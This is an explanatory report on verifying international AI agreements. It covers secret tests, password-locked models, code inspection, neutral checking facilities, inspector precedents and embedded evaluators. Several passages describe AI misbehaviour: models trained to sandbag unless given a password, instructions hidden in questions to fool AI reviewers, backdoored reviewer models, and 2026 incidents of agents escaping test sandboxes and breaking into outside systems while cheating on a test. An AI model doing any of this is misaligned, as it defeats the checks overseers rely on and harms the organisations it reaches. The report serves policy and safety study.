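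How much a refusal should count against A depends on how often honest states refuse. Suppose one state in ten is cheating, and cheats refuse 80 percent of the tests that would expose them. If honest states refuse 2 percent of tests, the probability that a refusing state is cheating is about 82 percent. If honest states refuse 20 percent of tests because they often suspect espionage, the probability is only about 31 percent. Better ways of checking hidden tests would therefore also help B, because honest states would have fewer reasons to refuse.

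B could exploit this rule by designing a test that looks harmless to everyone except A, because it touches on a secret only A knows about. A then has to take the test and risk the secret, or refuse and look guilty. It can't explain the refusal without giving the secret away. B could also learn from the pattern of refusals. If A accepts tests about tanks and ships but refuses one about submarines, B can guess that the secret involves submarines.

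A can also harm an honest Verifier. It could refuse every test that might expose it, claiming each time to suspect espionage, or demand one check after another until the deployment has gone ahead or B's questions have leaked. B can refuse A's checks in the procedure described earlier, but then B looks like the spy. Harack and colleagues count on this pressure, because a state that refuses a clearly harmless check embarrasses itself in front of its peers.

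The treaty could make a single refusal less serious. For example, B could commit to five different tests, A could refuse any two without giving a reason, and a random draw would choose among the other three. An honest A could avoid a test that worried it. A cheat would gain little, because any of the remaining tests could also expose it. B would have to write five times as many questions, but it could reuse the ones that stayed hidden.

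Developers have most of the power in commercial testing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies take part voluntarily and can withdraw without consequences, so evaluators have little leverage to protect their own secrets. They warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and put the models at risk.

### Secret code

A has secrets in its software as well as in its weights. Harack and colleagues suggest that the code of the training algorithm may be the most sensitive thing a state declares, because it contains many of the state's discoveries about AI. A could also use this code to cheat, by training the model to perform badly unless the question contains a password. The model would pass B's test of weapons knowledge, and A could use the password afterwards to restore its full performance.

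B therefore wants to examine the code, which raises the conflict over hidden questions again. If B writes a program that checks whether A uses a particular training technique, B learns something about how A builds its models. Twenty such checks could give B a fairly good outline of A's methods. A can refuse checks it considers too revealing, but it has to read B's program to identify them. Once A has read the whole program, it can write code that passes inspection and still hides the password. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to keep proposing different ways to show that the code complies, and say it is unclear where this would end.

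They offer several ideas that might help:

- The states could test the algorithm without reading it, by using it to train small models on known data and measuring how quickly performance improves with size. If the trend predicts a score of 70 percent for the full model and it gets only 30, A may have locked it. But the trend also shows B how good A's algorithm is.
- A could register a hash of the code, and A's own regulator could read the code and publicly vouch for it. If an international check later raised doubts, the regulator would lose credibility along with A. This probably helps most where the regulator is independent of the government.
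- The agreement could force A to publish the code after a few years, or before it trains a very large model. The registered hash would prove that A had published the right code. By then the code might be worth less to rivals, but a cheat would have had years to benefit.
- A could offer public access to a small model trained with the same algorithm, so that anyone could study it. Harack and colleagues think this may be entirely unworkable for sensitive models, because even a small one could reveal what the large one is for.

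B might also try to unlock the model directly. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide abilities behind a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often brought the abilities back. This is encouraging for B, but A would have to let B modify a copy of its model inside the machine. Harack and colleagues warn that a thorough enough lock might leave no trace of the ability for such training to strengthen. They treat any test result as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users often discover new abilities months after its release.

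### Reviewers that forget

An AI model might be able to work out what a secret test question is for and then have the question erased from its memory. Human reviewers would remember the question, and simple programs can't work out its purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could evaluate models and confirm complex properties without revealing anything else, though they say this depends on favorable developments in the technology.

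The same approach could work for B's questions. A and B agree on a public model and load it into the sealed machine together with B's declaration. The model reads all 1,100 questions, judges whether each one serves the declared purpose, and releases a single "yes" or "no" for the whole test. The machine then destroys the key to its memory. Because the review covers every question, a lone camouflage question would not go unread by chance, as it could with a random sample.

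Something similar has worked in a simulated market. Buyers of information can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. In 2024, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues built a marketplace in which AI agents inspected information for a buyer and forgot whatever they didn't buy. No rival government was trying to deceive the agents, so the experiment shows that the idea can work but provides little evidence of how secure it would be.

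An AI reviewer will sometimes object to an honest question by mistake. If it does so for one honest question in 1,000, it has about a 67 percent chance of objecting to at least one in a test of 1,100. The states would need a way to settle such objections, perhaps by showing the disputed question to a neutral person. B could also hide an instruction in a question telling the reviewer to approve the question. People have repeatedly fooled current models with such instructions.

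The states also have to trust whoever trained the reviewer. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that the maker of a model can hide a back door in it that nobody can feasibly find by testing the model, if standard cryptography is secure. A and B could each train a reviewer, and the machine could approve a test only if both reviewers agree. A back door in B's reviewer would then have no effect on A's. But A could train its reviewer to vote in a way that reveals one fact about B's questions, such as whether they mention a certain strain of anthrax.

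A private reviewer would solve one problem that defeated the simpler checks, because A could give it the list of secret projects, encrypted so that only the machine could read it. B would still see the verdict, so it could submit a test with one question about a suspected project, see whether the reviewer flagged it, and try another project the next time. Each flagged test would confirm a guess about what was on A's list, so A would have to limit how many tests B could submit.

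## Who runs and watches the checking facility

Any machine that holds A's weights and B's questions has to be in a building that somebody owns and guards. Most published attacks on enclaves need physical access, so whoever is alone with the machine can undo much of its protection. Harack and colleagues would therefore put it in a neutral verification data center that a third state or an international institution would run, and that both A and B would inspect and monitor. Several of their proposals depend on such a facility, and they call developing one, or discovering that nobody can, a major crux for the future of AI verification.

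### A building with two locks

A and B would each prefer to have the facility on their own territory. Giving B a guarded compound inside A, like an embassy, would only partly help B. A could still control which people and equipment reached the compound, listen for signals coming out of it, and ultimately seize it by force. Harack and colleagues think a state that isn't closely aligned with either side may be one of the best hosts. Such a host would gain little power, although it could threaten to close the facility. They suggest opening several facilities in different countries to weaken that threat.

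Inside, A and B would share physical control, so normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Making the building trustworthy is a large task. In 1985, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure, and it later had to replace the top floors. Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors would have to check every inch of an existing building, which could use up some of the time saved by converting it.

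If the building has no network connection, A delivers its weights and B delivers its questions on encrypted disks. The decryption keys travel separately, and each state encrypts its key so that only the checking machine can read it.

If the building is connected, Harack and colleagues would add a gateway that enforces encryption under both states' keys. It removes two layers of encryption from incoming data and adds two layers to outgoing data. Suppose the states want to store a test record, the number 47, outside the building in case of a later dispute. The gateway adds A's key, 38, then B's key, 61, and keeps the last two digits of the total, which are 46. If A subtracts only its own key, it gets 08, and if B subtracts only its own, it gets 85. Recovering 47 requires subtracting both keys. Real ciphers work differently, but they also make a stolen copy useless unless A and B both help to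 decrypt it. A neutral party could hold a third key. However, the gateway itself handles the data unencrypted, so a state that had taken control of it wouldn't need any key.

In the test of weapons knowledge, only the verdict and the agreed hashes leave in readable form. The chip then destroys its temporary memory key, but a cautious A might want the hardware destroyed as well. A model with a trillion weights needs 13 chips, which would cost $390,000 at the prices assumed earlier, a small sum for a test between great powers. The disks and network cards would also have to be destroyed, because they have their own memory.

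Harack and colleagues suggest each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every such device without the other's consent, in case the building is attacked. A could abuse this right to stop a test. But as long as nothing leaves the machine before the verdict, A doesn't know whether it is about to fail, and the treaty could count an unexplained wipe as a refusal.

They think construction could begin immediately. The main technical barriers are security problems for which nobody has published a robust solution, and letting two rivals inspect everything makes those problems harder.

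### Watching a sealed building

The safest building for secrets is air-gapped, meaning it can't send or receive remote signals of any kind. Cutting the cables is fairly easy, but radio waves, sound, and the people who walk in and out are much harder to control.

An air gap also creates a problem that Harack and colleagues raise but don't resolve. A and B both want to know from outside that nobody has tampered with the machines, which requires some information to come out. If the cameras and sensors are also behind the air gap, neither state can easily tell whether the other has subverted them.

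How much a monitoring link could leak depends on its speed. A security camera might send 5 million bits per second. If someone found a way to replace the picture with data, the link could carry a model with 100 billion one-byte weights out of the building in less than two days. A light that shows "all well" or "alarm" once a minute would take about 1.5 million years to send the same model, but even the light could leak the answer to the camouflage question. The timing of an alarm can carry more information, because an alarm could come in any of the 1,440 minutes of a day, and each minute could stand for a different message.

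The states could limit this by agreeing that any alarm ends the test and erases the machine. A saboteur could then send only one short message per test, and sending it would trigger an investigation.

Harack and colleagues note that a wired facility is easier to watch, because the states can specify which kinds of information may leave and closely control that flow. The split fibers from Cankaya's design would suit this, since both states would receive identical copies of the monitoring data. State A, however, would have to accept a permanent line out of the building that holds its weights. Harack and colleagues would consider an air gap for cases that need extreme security but not a quick answer.

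The outside of the building is less of a problem. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides monitor the portals through which chips and other materials pass. They expect existing fences and cameras to be enough if both sides can monitor them, and think this could be ready within two years. International inspectors would probably install their own cameras, pointed at the chips.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a precedent for stationing permanent inspectors at a gate. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a factory in Utah. The Americans installed a large X-ray machine to examine what left the Soviet plant. In March 1990, Soviet officials took three missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how to operate the machine. They later settled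 the dispute, and the inspections continued.

### Assessors who can't forget

Some questions about a model may be too hard for an agreed program to answer. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could answer them until better programs exist, challenge the programs' results, or take over when an automatic check finds something wrong. People would be most useful for checking small files, such as a plan for how A will use a model.

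The assessors would work inside the neutral facility. A would have to approve each access through a vote in the confidential computing system, and the assessors would see only the approved parts of the data or summaries of them. For each judgment, an assessor would send both states one bit indicating whether the material complies. Harack and colleagues leave open how to send it, but one of their suggestions is a flag visible from far outside the building, which would need no software or cable.

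The flag limits what assessors can say while inside, but after they leave they still remember what they saw. A moderate restriction would ban them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. An extreme one would have them live and work for years in isolated places that A had inspected. Harack and colleagues consider the extreme version unworkable in most situations, but would reserve it for a crisis that could otherwise end an important agreement. The assessors could look at the most sensitive material first, then do less sensitive work while the restrictions lasted. Neutral reviewers of B's secret questions would presumably need similar restrictions.

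Adding assessors makes the verdict harder to corrupt but a leak more likely. Suppose each assessor has a 5 percent chance of secretly working for one of the states, independently of the others. If three assessors decide by majority vote instead of one deciding alone, the chance that corrupt assessors control the verdict falls from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent. The chance that at least one of them leaks secrets rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. B might therefore want a large panel and A a small one. Banning assessors from certain jobs wouldn't do much to prevent leaks, because an assessor can pass on a secret in one conversation.

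### A rival, a neutral state or an international body

Harack and colleagues distinguish between direct verification, in which a state or an international organization examines the computing itself, and indirect verification, which relies on an intermediary such as the inspected state's regulator. They expect Verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them better information, and Provers to prefer an intermediary because it keeps foreigners away from their secrets. Civil aviation partly uses indirect verification, with an international organization checking whether each country enforces the international standards. B could hardly accept indirect verification for a secret model that A's government wants to deploy.

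Having the rival, B, do the checking gives B the most confidence, because its own experts see the evidence. But it also brings the visitors most dangerous to A into the building.

A neutral state has less reason than a rival to steal a country's model weights, but it may lack the experts to recognize a trick, and a great power can put pressure on it. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that the equipment is free of tampering. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries during and after the Cold War. In 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that American and West German intelligence agencies had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines to read customers' messages. A neutral host should therefore inspect its own suppliers as carefully as the two rivals.

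An international body can hire experts from many countries and is most useful when an agreement has more than two members. Harack and colleagues note the usual difficulty that member states must see enough of the body's work to trust it, but the body must not leak information. Such bodies also take a long time to acquire real powers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before states agreed on its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s. The paper also reports that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Negotiations on those inspections collapsed in 2001. AI companies would have similar reasons to object to inspections.

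Two of these approaches can work together. Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programs, set up a joint agency in 1991. Inspectors from each country examine the other's facilities, and the IAEA inspects both countries. For AI, B's experts could work alongside an international team, so that B wouldn't have to rely on the team's honesty and other states wouldn't have to take B's word. But this would put two groups of outsiders near A's weights.

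### What treaties allow the host to check

Existing treaties give the inspected state considerable power over inspectors. Under New START, the host could examine the inspectors' equipment in advance to satisfy itself that no item could do anything unconnected with the inspection, and it could hold back any item that failed this test. When the inspectors wanted a photograph, one of the host's escorts took it.

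By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspecting body approve each type of equipment, keep it in its own custody and protect it against alteration. That body is the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). When inspectors arrive, the host may check, in their presence, that each item has the secretariat's identifying documents and devices and matches the approved description. It may refuse any item that doesn't.

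The second rule suits AI much better. No state could show that a modern computer can be used only for inspections, because it can run any program. Reproducible builds and hashes make it much easier to compare a computer's software with an approved version, but comparing the chips is still difficult.

The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another. The host may then cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers, and let the inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. It may also limit sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals or their breakdown products. This limit works like an information barrier. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these protections would work in a serious dispute.

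Both organizations have rules about the inspectors themselves:

- OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The organization must tell a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities there.
- If an OPCW employee breaks the rules, the director-general can impose penalties and, in serious cases, waive the employee's legal immunity. A special commission can consider disputes over leaks, but the organization itself isn't liable for what its staff reveal.
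- The IAEA's model agreement requires a state's consent to each inspector. The state may send escorts, as long as they don't delay the work, and may insist that the agency study particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises.
- The IAEA may not pass on what it learns, apart from limited reporting to its board and to staff who need the information.

These rules mostly punish a leak after it has happened, and the host can abuse them. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced IAEA inspectors, who the agency said made up about a third of its core group for Iran. Iran had the legal right to do this, but the agency called the decision disproportionate and said it seriously affected its work.

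### Espionage through UNSCOM

The best-known case of inspectors serving another purpose comes from Iraq. In 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments and relied on those governments for intelligence and technical equipment.

In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad through relay stations that American technicians had built and maintained. That March, the Post reported that some of the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's leaders reportedly didn't know about the antennas.

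Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies and had expelled the Americans among them in 1997, took the reports as proof. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anybody and said it accepted help from governments only to disarm Iraq. The US State Department said American intelligence had supported the inspections and had not worked with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. Iraq had deceived the inspectors, most seriously by hiding its biological weapons program until 1995.

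UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. Hans Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that the commission give them none in return. Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002.

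If the reports are right, an honest inspection body installed a rigged monitoring system without knowing it. The operator of a neutral data center would face the same danger from any state that donated cameras, network equipment or technicians. Hiring independent staff doesn't remove this danger. The safeguards used for the chips, including random selection and split outgoing fibers, would have to cover the security equipment too.

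### Iran and the IAEA

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed nuclear sites that the agency had been inspecting. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in early July.

Iranian officials say the agency helped the attackers politically. In a 2026 letter described in Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi recalled that the attacks had begun less than 24 hours after the 2025 resolution and asked whether the agency was again providing political cover for hostile acts. In November 2026, Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that holding Iran responsible for the interrupted monitoring meant blaming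 the victim, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says it can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. In its November report, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency encouraged Iran to let inspectors return gradually. It last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the bombed sites, which it says would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Under its rules, the agency should check such material every month, according to The Insider's *AP*, but it has been unable to since June 2025.

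Iran has allowed inspectors into undamaged facilities such as the Bushehr power reactor. On September 9, 2026, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight states abstained. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. In mid-November, Iran said that it remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but that cooperation would not change while the current situation continued, according to Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026).

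One of Iran's objections applies even if the inspectors do nothing wrong. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suggested that the request to visit the bombed sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He gave no evidence for this in the reported remarks. Even without such a motive, an accurate report on which equipment and material had survived would help anyone planning another strike. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the agency to keep its work confidential.

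A verdict on an AI model could be dangerous in the same way. If A's model fails the test of weapons knowledge, B learns that A has a dangerous model and might use the result to justify sabotage or an attack. Limiting the machine's output to an accurate pass or fail can't prevent this. The treaty would have to specify who receives a "fail" and what they may do about it, for example by giving A time to fix the model before other states can respond. It should also keep the checking facility's records from revealing where A's data centers are, unless the rules require A to disclose their locations.

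### Tests that reached outsiders

Incidents at two AI companies in 2026 were a different kind of warning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and had then entered outside organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured, that the earliest incidents dated from April, and that three organizations were affected.

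Neither company wanted this to happen, so the incidents are strong evidence that an honest, skilled tester can be wrong about whether its own test is sealed. They are weaker evidence about a purpose-built facility, which would have blocked this route by having no internet connection. But most plans for a neutral data center are designed as if A and B were the only possible attackers, and a capable model under test could also try to get out or tamper with the result. So someone other than the person who built the test environment should check its isolation before each test, and both states should be able to stop the test.

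The investigators who examine such incidents can make mistakes too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, looked into the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Their researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a limit of the investigation. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

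### The accord, the dialogue and the embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the auditors' reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method.

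It also doesn't say who would check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Her company sells such assessments and would probably benefit from these rules, but the gap she describes is real.

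The US-China dialogue hasn't reached this question, because it has not yet produced any agreement for inspectors to verify.

The companies' own pledges go further. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The table lists the resulting arrangements, which differ considerably, and an earlier trial at OpenAI, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The terms at Anthropic come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and from Mother Jones.

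| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher each, escorted, using OpenAI devices that never left the building | Broad summary only. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the removals | CNA |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR's own reports. Anthropic can ask to remove only a few kinds of information, and METR can object publicly | UA.News |
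| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects which employees they may speak to | Two reports. OpenAI can request removals, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | thezvi, Mother Jones |

The escorts and company devices protect secrets, as the host's rights do under arms control treaties. OpenAI and its rivals worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor, much as states worry about foreign inspectors. But the companies also choose their evaluators and set most of the terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four new assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public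 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The pledges only partly address the evaluators' own conflicts of interest. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet it is paying its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. None of the reported terms requires an outside body to review the evaluators' methods or conclusions.

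One of Apollo's terms could be useful in a treaty. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An assessor in the neutral data center could have a similar right to report that A had withheld access, without revealing what the assessor had asked to see. A and B would have to include this third possible message, alongside "complies" and "doesn't comply", in the information allowed to leave the building.
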